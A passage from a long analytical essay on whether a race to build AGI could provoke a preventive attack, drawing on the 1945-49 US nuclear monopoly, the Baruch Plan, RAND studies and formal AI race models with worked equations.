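Bostrom's example works only if the United States had something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which is doubtful. According to declassified government figures, it had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), a history of American nuclear policy, dates the first American nuclear strategy, the "atomic blitz", to 1948, when the monopoly had little more than a year left.

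In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the offensive to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into Western Europe.

The United States had relatively few bombs during its nuclear monopoly, and by the time its arsenal was large, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. A holder of a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be able to dominate the world, so American behavior from 1945 to 1949 may be no guide to how such a holder would act. The monopoly is still evidence that a government can be the only one with nuclear weapons for four years and be unable to rule the world, which might reasonably reassure the rivals of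 an AI leader.

Military difficulties do not fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. Few American officials wanted a war, and a government that had wanted one could have built bombs faster. Historians cannot easily tell how much Truman was restrained by unwillingness and how much by a lack of military means. This is the precedent's most important uncertainty for predicting how an AI leader would act, since a large enough lead might remove the obstacles to winning but would not remove a president's moral objections to war.

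### What the rivals knew

American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb but badly misjudged when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as twenty years. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. A president who had relied on such estimates to plan an attack at the last safe moment would have been years too late.

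The Soviet Union was behind the United States in developing nuclear weapons, and it knew from its spies in the Manhattan Project that its rival was building a decisive weapon. It responded by copying the work. The case is weak evidence about AGI, because the two countries were allies against Germany at the time and Soviet bombers could not have reached New Mexico. Still, stealing a rival's work is usually easier than bombing it, and a state that expects to catch up by theft has less reason to attack.

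Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that the companies' security is good enough to prevent it. But he adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A government may therefore obtain its rival's technical reports and not be alarmed by them.

In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris that confirmed the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear bomb. AI development offers no such signal. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a first nuclear weapon clearly changes a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. A RAND employee writing in the newsletter Geopolitics of AGI argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify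 starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The start of an intelligence explosion would be a threshold of a sort, but outsiders might learn of it only from the results.

### Ownership and dual use

Atomic energy was dual-use, in that the same materials and plants served civilian and military purposes. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants therefore proposed giving one owner control of the dangerous steps, which was possible because every route to a bomb began with uranium or thorium. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) writes that a similar approach might suit AI if the systems pose serious risks of broad harm, need substantial resources to acquire and use, and have physical assets that others can monitor and control.

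The most advanced AI now meets the second and third conditions fairly well, because it depends on large numbers of specialised chips. An international authority could own the biggest data centres, and a national one above the permitted size would then be a violation in itself, like the unlicensed uranium mine. But AI Frontiers points out that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, whereas uranium must be mined. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Owning the chips might give the authority control for some years, which could be very valuable, but not the lasting control that the consultants hoped for.

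The economic sacrifice would also be greater than in 1946, when civilian atomic power was only a hope and hardly anyone's income depended on it. A government that handed its largest data centres to an international body today would be giving up part of an industry that its companies and public services already use every day. Rendall and his co-authors report several recent proposals for an international monopoly along the lines of the two 1946 plans, and think the proposals face some of the same obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

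Baruch's demand for automatic punishment addressed a real problem, since a country that seized the Authority's plants could have had bombs before the Security Council finished debating. But the demand also gave the Soviet Union one of its main reasons to refuse. The problem is worse for AI if a violator can quickly grow too strong to punish. Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The record since 1957 supports this for nuclear weapons, where a state that cheats for a while gains a few warheads. Partial enforcement is much less reassuring if one successful cheater could dominate everyone else.

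### Hiroshima, accidents and public opinion

The most thorough use of the episode came after most of the early AI writing had appeared. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies.

"International Control of Powerful Technology: Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons" found that radical schemes for international control can get broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". Secrecy was likely to matter and might do harm. The public could push governments towards cooperation, though it was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Technical experts could be critical to the outcome if they understood politics. Policymaking looked more like "muddling through" than clear-eyed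 grand strategy. Oppenheimer illustrates the point about experts, because his idea shaped the American proposal until Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present it.

The finding about muddling through is a reason not to model governments as careful calculators. Truman took Acheson's report, let Baruch alter it, and continued to build bombs, rather than weighing a first strike, a treaty and an arms race against one another and choosing the best. The American or Chinese government might drift in the same way when facing the other's AGI project. Such drift would make a deliberate preventive war less likely, but it would also make anyone less likely to carry out a plan to avoid one.

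BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation for people studying AI policy, says governments may adopt proposals that would normally look naive when a technology is spectacularly disruptive or when there is a sense of crisis in international politics. Both conditions held in 1946. The world had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, and the compilation notes that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control them. If AI offers no equivalent of Hiroshima, a government will find it harder to accept a treaty as drastic as Baruch's or to justify a war to its citizens.

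The risk of accidents gives rivals a reason to agree on AI that they lacked in 1946, when neither side feared that the other's bombs would escape control and destroy both countries. Rendall and colleagues see a better precedent for cooperation on safety in permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because it was safer if its enemy's weapons were secure. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

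Sharing permissive action links was probably possible because it required neither side to give up weapons, admit inspectors or trust the other's promises. But it did nothing to end the arms race. Joint safety research would have a similar limit, since it would ease the fear of an accident but not of domination.

### When states attack to stop a shift in power

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), conducted the first systematic study of how far AGI would make preventive war more likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they developed a framework of variables that affect this risk and considered three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

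Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic, quotes their list of variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable the state thinks conflict with the rival is, where conflict includes extreme demands that a stronger rival might make later

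Burdette and Demelash's framework fits 1945–1949 well, though they did not write it to explain those years. The expected shift in power was large, but the Americans could hope to stay ahead after the first Soviet test. An attack was unlikely to be effective, since the United States had few bombs and knew little about where the Soviet plants were. It would have killed millions of people and might have led to the loss of Western Europe. Most officials did not believe war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. People who thought as von Neumann did were much closer to believing it, and this may explain why they wanted to attack better than any disagreement over military facts does.

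The case also belongs to the type that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, an attack to preserve a monopoly, yet no attack took place. This supports their judgement that the absolute probability is low, at least when the leader cannot win easily, though one case cannot refute their claim about relative likelihood.

Clark paraphrases the study as finding that a state is more likely to attack if it is "in the lead" and believes the technology is immensely powerful. This combines two findings. The passage he quotes concerns beliefs and would also apply to a state that is behind. An attack is most likely if a state's leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

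Clark worries that advisers who help officials understand how powerful AI might be could start a war, because those officials become more likely to think an attack worthwhile. Tomasik had worried in 2013 that publicity would start a race sooner. The nuclear case is little help in judging Clark's concern, because Hiroshima had already shown everyone how powerful the bomb was. But the Acheson–Lilienthal Report appeared less than eight months after Hiroshima, so knowledge of the danger can lead to proposals for control as well as demands for war.

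Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make attacks less effective and more costly, which addresses their second and third variables. But dispersal works against control on the 1946 model, which depends on a few large facilities that an authority can own or watch. It makes a government's promise to limit its data centres harder to verify, so the government would probably have to choose early between dispersal and verifiable limits.

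### Rivals who already have nuclear weapons

In 1946 the Soviet Union could answer an attack only with conventional forces. Any state that might build AGI before 2030 is likely to be the United States or China, and both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI adds that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would therefore risk worse retaliation than in 1946, and in this respect the case for restraint is stronger than the precedent suggests.

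The effect on the incentive to attack is less simple, because nuclear weapons also protect the state that falls behind, provided that AI does not make them useless. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear a superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on why wars happen, argues in the Perry World House and RAND volume that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. If Fearon is right, a state can lose the AGI race and remain safe from conquest, just as China remained safe while it trailed the superpowers in missiles for decades. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

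They also worry that governments could misjudge each other's strength, because AI can't be counted like planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could disagree about which of them is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. These dangers could arise in an ordinary crisis, without any decision to attack an AGI project. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

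The comparison with the 1940s fits only if there is a race. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They mention that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In 1946, by contrast, Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one, much as Stimson feared that flaunting the bomb would push the Soviet Union to build its own.

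They apply a similar criticism to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who recommended in 2024 that the United States race ahead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. He seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. The United States also negotiated from strength in 1946, when it had a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union preferred to build its own bomb. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would give much more leverage than a few atomic bombs, but that prospect would also give China a stronger reason to act sooner.

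Despite their doubts about preventive war, Rendall and his co-authors think states might risk a nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest how far that precedent applies. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could check from the air that they had left. He chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted, and the Soviet Union received concessions for removing the missiles, including an American promise not to invade Cuba. The crisis is good evidence that a nuclear power will run a serious risk to prevent a shift in the balance, but poor evidence that it will bomb a rival's project. A government trying the same thing against an AGI project could not show its allies photographs of an intelligence explosion, and would have no simple way to check that the rival had stopped.

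## Formal race models and the missing option to attack

Shulman and Armstrong announced a simple game-theoretic model of a risky AI arms race in a 2011 abstract. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) presented the model two years later and examined how much safety competing teams will give up to finish first. The teams can be as reckless as they like but cannot attack one another, so the model does not estimate the risk of preventive war. However, its formulas are simple enough that one can add an option to attack and see what changes.

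### How the race works

Suppose *n* teams are competing to build the first AI. Each team draws its capability *c* at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 1 (total safety) to 0 (none). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

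For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and precautions of 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.8 and precautions of 0.4, which scores 0.4. The risk of disaster is then 60 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so if µ is 10, capability will nearly always decide the race. If µ is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

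A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that expected the winner to dominate it would have a high *e*, though perhaps not 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) equates defeat by a rival with a catastrophe such as nuclear war in its race model, but concedes that this is probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

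### What the teams know

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They find that the equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, since that is the chance that its AI succeeds, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

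*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. The gain from overtaking a rival shrinks as *s* falls, because it matters less who wins when the winner's AI will probably cause a disaster.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and the equilibrium is

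*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a disaster risk of 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, what matters is the margin ∆ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with precautions *s*, the runner-up has to go below *s* − ∆, so winning is worth at most *s* − ∆ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can be careful only up to the point where these are equal, which is

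*s* = ∆/*e*

or full precautions if ∆ is greater than *e*. The overall disaster risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*, and otherwise that expression plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
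| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information. A team that knows nothing has an equal chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil a possible win by cutting precautions, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low, as in the last row. But as µ grows, risk falls much faster with private information, because a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak, while with public information it only requires the top two to be close.

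In the public-information case, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, that this need not hold if states can wait and learn. In each period, their players choose whether to deploy the technology or keep studying it. If enmity is high and the laggard has something fairly effective to deploy, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the risk falls if it catches up. They compare the laggard to a runner who is some way behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting corners. A state in that position might also consider force, but their model doesn't include that option.

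### The advice that follows

Armstrong and his co-authors use their results to recommend steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little, although they think this depends mostly on the technology itself. They also recommend lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also favour mergers because more teams usually mean more danger, except under private information at high µ. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the formula gives a disaster risk of 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, since it is unlikely that all five are weak.

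They suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when µ and enmity are low, and keep their knowledge to themselves when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society*, they added a condition to the abstract, that these results should "persist in more realistic models". By then, Bostrom had restated the model without the algebra in *Superintelligence*, and Brundage had criticised the model as too simple.

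Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't suggest warning the teams how terrible a disaster would be, though their model implies that this would help. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so if the disaster gets worse and defeat does not, *e* falls and every team takes more care. Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and a disaster is equally likely and costs each of them the same amount *D*, whichever deploys. The expected loss is therefore the same whether a state leads or follows, so a larger *D* doesn't make either state wait.

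The two models differ in what a competitor's own caution can achieve. In the 2013 model, a careless winner creates a danger that a careful winner would have avoided. Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, when the AI is equally safe in either state's hands. But Tan also assumes that more research time makes the AI safer, which gives both states a reason to wait that the comparison leaves out. According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan considers states already in one.

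Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying first, not launching a preemptive strike. Tan does compare the race with a nuclear standoff, where a larger *D* discourages a first strike because a state that holds back survives. A state considering an attack on a rival's AGI project may face a situation unlike either the race or the standoff. If it believes that the rival's AI could kill everyone, it can't count on surviving by holding back, but an attack might remove the danger.

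### Why no team can attack

In the 2013 model, each team decides only how careful to be. It cannot spy on a rival, sabotage its work or defend itself. Each team draws its capability at the start and nothing a rival does can change it, so the model cannot represent a raid on a data centre meant to reduce a rival's capability.

The teams also choose only once, so no team has to decide whether to act as another pulls ahead, and no victim can retaliate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, list the model among static ones with known endpoints, which cannot show whether a threat to retaliate would sustain an agreement. For the same reason, such models cannot show whether a threat of attack would deter a leader.

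In the model, all the harm comes from the winner's AI. According to a footnote, a reckless team that builds a disastrous AI before anyone else has "won" the race. The losers do no damage, however angry or frightened they are. Anything the winner does to them afterwards, including a disarming strike, can enter the model only through *e*. The model can therefore represent the fear that leads to a preventive attack, but a team can act on that fear only by lowering its own precautions.

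Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that *e* could be greater than 1 for teams that would rather see an AI disaster than see a rival win, but they call this "beyond the scope" of the paper. This omission matters here because a government with that preference would accept a very destructive war to stop its rival.

Shulman and Armstrong had listed four things in 2011 on which the risk of catastrophe would depend:

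- the number of competitors
- the amount of random noise in development times
- the exchange rate between risk and speed
- the strength of each competitor's preference for developing safe AI first

The 2013 model keeps the number of competitors as *n*, and enmity roughly replaces the preference for being first. The random noise and the exchange rate are combined into a single quantity, µ, which sets both the spread of the teams' capabilities and how much that spread matters compared with cutting corners. The 2013 model also adds what the teams know as a factor, which produced the most surprising result. Neither version gives teams the option to attack.

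Another footnote in the 2013 paper lists possible refinements to the model, but an option to attack is not among them. Information about capabilities could be fuzzy, enmity could differ between pairs of teams, safety levels and outcomes could be uncertain, and a gradual process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium. Separate levels of enmity would help to represent allies and adversaries in the same race, and a gradual process would give a team time to see that it was losing.

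Armstrong and his co-authors don't explain why their model leaves out attacks. They describe it as a simplified model of races in which cutting precautions makes disaster more likely, and say that this is enough to yield useful insights. They were aware that force was possible, since the 2011 abstract described a leader disarming its nuclear rivals, and Bostrom wrote about a "desperate strike" in 2014. The most likely reason for the omission is that they cared most about accidents. The 2011 abstract says that accidental risk deserves special attention because it threatens human extinction, and Bostrom gave a similar reason in his book for concentrating on precautions. The word "teams" may also have played a part, because it covers companies and university groups, which don't usually use force against each other. Including an attack would also have required at least one more stage and two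 or three more parameters in an eight-page paper.

### An illustration with a strike

The calculation in this part is an illustration and does not come from the 2013 paper. Take two teams with public information, and let the leader's margin ∆ be at most *e*. The leader's AI succeeds with probability ∆/*e*, so the runner-up expects

(1 − *e*)∆/*e*

At *e* = 1 this is zero, because for the runner-up a safe defeat and a disaster are equally bad.

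Now let the runner-up attack before the leader's AI is finished. With probability *q* the attack ends the leader's project for good, and the runner-up, left alone, takes full precautions and receives 1. Otherwise the race goes on as before. The attack costs *w* either way, on the same scale, and *w* includes the expected harm from retaliation. Attacking is the better choice if

*q* × [1 − (1 − *e*)∆/*e*] > *w*

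At *e* = 1 the condition is simply *q* > *w*.

The expression in brackets, (1 − ∆/*e*) + ∆, is what the runner-up gains from a successful attack. The part in parentheses is the chance that the leader's AI causes a disaster, which is the safety motive for attacking. The final ∆ is the enmity multiplied by the chance that the leader succeeds, and it represents the fear of domination. Higher enmity makes the leader's success worse for the runner-up but also less likely, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

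Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and ∆ is 0.25. The leader's AI then has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the runner-up's expected utility is 0.25. A successful attack is therefore worth 0.75 to the runner-up, of which 0.5 comes from the fear of an accident and 0.25 from the fear of domination. With a 40 per cent chance of working, an attack benefits the runner-up on balance if its losses from attacking are below 0.3. At *e* = 1 with the same ∆, that limit rises to 0.4.

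A harm of 1 equals the difference between winning safely and an AI disaster. If retaliation were certain and that harmful, no attack would be worthwhile at any *e* up to 1, however likely it was to succeed. But retaliation is not certain, and a 30 per cent risk of such a war would make *w* only 0.3. A government's estimate of how the other side would respond therefore matters as much as its view of AI.

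The leader has a reason to attack too. If it removed the runner-up, it could take full precautions, which would raise its expected payoff by 1 − ∆/*e*. The runner-up would gain ∆ more from attacking. In a very close race, both have nearly equal reasons to attack, and each may fear that the other is about to. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions gains nothing from an attack in this model, although a real government might still want to attack to protect its monopoly.

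### Desperation and enmity above 1

When *e* is below 1, the runner-up in the illustration gains most from an attack when the race is close, because a leader under pressure neglects safety and its AI is likely to cause a disaster. As the margin grows, the leader becomes more careful and the runner-up's gain falls from 1 towards *e*. In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, the side that is behind is tempted to strike as its rival visibly pulls ahead.

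Bostrom's pattern returns when enmity is above 1. The formula *s* = ∆/*e* no longer holds in that range, since it would require the runner-up to take less than zero precautions. The leader can instead take precautions of ∆, and even a runner-up that abandons all safety cannot overtake it. Further enmity therefore doesn't make the race more dangerous, but it does make an attack more attractive. The gain from attacking is now 1 + (*e* − 1)∆ for margins up to 1, so it rises with both enmity and the leader's margin.

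With *e* = 2 and a margin of 0.5, for example, a successful attack is worth 1.5 to the runner-up. If the attack had an 80 per cent chance of success, the runner-up would accept a loss of up to 1.2 to carry it out, which is more than the difference in payoff between winning safely and an AI disaster. Such a desperate strike makes most sense in the cases that the 2013 paper sets aside.

Perhaps few governments are in that position. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also keep *e* below 1 and call this an important limit on their analysis. Their example is two rival leaders who would each rather see the other rule the world than have nuclear war annihilate both countries. This seems right for most governments. But a dictator who expected to be killed after a defeat might feel differently, and he would be the one deciding.

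### What a strike does to the advice

The advice to reduce enmity still holds when the model includes an option to attack. Lower enmity makes the leader more careful and defeat easier to bear, so it reduces the runner-up's reason to attack. Steering research towards approaches that don't reward risk-taking also helps, though mainly by removing the fear of an accident. At *e* = 1, steering research this way doesn't make an attack less likely, because the runner-up thinks defeat is as bad as a disaster even if the leader's AI is safe.

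Ignorance about capabilities still looks beneficial when teams can attack each other. If there are two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither team knows anybody's capability, both take full precautions and each expects a payoff of 0.5. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success, *q*, is more than twice the payoff lost by attacking, *w*. If *q* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.3, neither team attacks. Once capabilities are public, the less capable team expects a payoff of zero, so the same attack becomes worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues add that complacency may make governments less likely to start a preventive war, but may also lead them to underestimate the danger of rogue AI.

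Merging three rival teams into two may make the race safer but war more likely, while merging all three removes both dangers. With three teams, a runner-up that destroys the leader's project becomes the new leader, with a margin ∆′ over the third team, and has to cut corners to keep it. At *e* = 1 an attack is then worthwhile only if *q*∆′ > *w*. With ∆′ at 0.25 and a 40 per cent chance of success, *w*, the loss from attacking, would have to be below 0.1. If the third team merges with either of the others, the limit rises to 0.4, because a successful attacker has no rival left.

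The assumption that an attack ends the leader's project for good is optimistic, as an attack might only delay it. The model could represent a delay as a reduction in the leader's capability. If *e* = 0.5 and the margin is 0.25, as before, sabotage that lowers the leader's capability by 0.15 shrinks its lead to 0.10. The leader then cuts its precautions from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent and lowers the saboteur's own prospects from 0.25 to 0.10.

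A somewhat stronger attack doesn't help either. If the leader loses 0.35, the attacker takes the lead by 0.10, but it then has to cut corners itself, and its expected payoff is only 0.20. Even an attack that was certain to work and used none of the attacker's resources would benefit the attacker only if it set the leader back by more than (2 − *e*)∆, which here is one and a half times the leader's original lead. This result counts against limited sabotage as a mild alternative to war. But it assumes that both sides keep racing as the model predicts, and an attack might instead frighten them into negotiating.

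Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and they hope the threat of sabotage will be enough. The illustration can't test this idea, because its leader doesn't know an attack is possible and so cannot give anything up to avoid one.

The model's two teams also cannot make a deal. Stafford and Trager modelled a deal in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return, as the nuclear powers shared civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal holds because the laggard could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. Regular payments would not work, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would expect this. A laggard that could also attack could still threaten the leader when it was too far behind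 to race. Payments might then hold for longer, though both sides would live under the threat of war.

### Other models

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. Only the most competitive teams take part, so there will probably be few of them. An intermediate prize, for a result short of a dominant AGI, makes it more likely that some team will develop the dominant one, and so makes public control more urgent. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using public procurement to make winning less valuable and give teams more reason to cooperate. In the model, teams can only spend on research or stay out. That is reasonable for companies, but a government that couldn't keep up could still use military force against a rival's project.

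*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) takes an evolutionary approach to the race. According to Stafford and Trager, this framework doesn't model strategic choice and assumes that a process like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Attacking a rival's project is a deliberate choice, so such a model is badly suited to explaining it.

Political scientists did have suitable models. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe mention one in a footnote, a 2016 model of nuclear proliferation by Bas and Coe in which one state tries to master a technology while another tries to deter it. This is much closer to preventive war against an AGI project than any of the AI race models. However, the deterring state is not racing to build the technology itself, and the model leaves out the risk that the technology destroys its maker.

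Later models added time, learning and bargaining, but most still left out the option to attack. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states race over many periods and learn as they go, but force appears only when a state uses the finished technology, such as a new cyberweapon, against its rival. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Conflict is one of the dangers that make racing unattractive, but neither state can choose it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing. The exception is Patell and Guest's signalling game, in which the rival can attack first. They adapted it from Fearon's work on how states show that they are willing to fight. Their leader has no competitor in the race and its AI cannot cause an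 accident, so the rival would attack only out of fear of domination. If the leader's AI is perfectly safe and an attack is certain to work, the condition in the illustration becomes *e* > *w*, which matches their assumption that domination would be worse for the rival than war.

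## Policy papers and research agendas from 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, became a small academic field. Its members often worried about races but wrote much less about one state attacking another's AGI project. Bostrom did not mention such an attack in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh named conflict as a risk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field, Dafoe called for research on conflict between states. The closest analysis came in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where Bostrom described technologies that reward whoever strikes first, but he gave AI only a few lines.

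### Openness and the length of a lead

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their AI research. He asked how more openness would affect the long-term problems of making an advanced AI do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

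Openness shortens leads because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work that can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A leader who is a year ahead can do the work, but one who is a month ahead has to skip it or let a less careful developer overtake. The leader faces the same choice if a safe AI would run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

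Openness also affects who can win. In a simple model in one of Bostrom's endnotes, an AI requires *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers finds all of them within *y* years with probability

[1 − exp(−*rny*)]ᵏ

In a model Bostrom discusses, a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in a set period, and a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance. The group is about 6.5 times as likely as the individual to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 276 times as likely when three are missing. Openness helps small groups because published research leaves fewer ideas to find. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but this effect matters for preventive war because a state can find and threaten a large government project far more easily than a few people in an office.

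Bostrom reports the concern that autonomous weapons might make states more willing to go to war, and suggests that robots able to track submarines could challenge nuclear deterrence. He also worries about a world in which many independent powers hold advanced AI and some new weapon makes attack much easier than defence. He comes closest to discussing interference with a rival's project when he hopes that shared benefits would lead to a race in which competitors at least "do not actively work against one another".

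Bostrom's analysis still bears on preventive war. A shorter lead makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, so a rival has less to fear from waiting. Openness about capabilities has a less certain effect. Bostrom, who had nationalisation in mind, expected it to help a government see "exactly when and where it would need to intervene" to keep control of advanced AI. A foreign government could learn from the same publications when and where to attack, but it could also learn that the project was much further from success than it had feared.

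However, a rival could not count on openness lasting. Bostrom pointed out that if developers can stop publishing whenever they like, their openness is not a credible promise to share the results.

### Conflict as a risk and as a research question

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they named included that competitors might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely. They also discussed what researchers could do about these risks and how to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration. The paper jointly won the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

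The distinction between race rhetoric and an actual race is especially relevant to preventive war. Competitors cut corners because they are really competing, whereas an attack requires only that one government believes another is about to gain a decisive advantage. Race rhetoric can produce that belief even if the other side isn't racing. But a greater risk of conflict could mean many things, including a war over Taiwan that a race had made more bitter, so mentioning that risk is not the same as predicting an attack on an AGI project.

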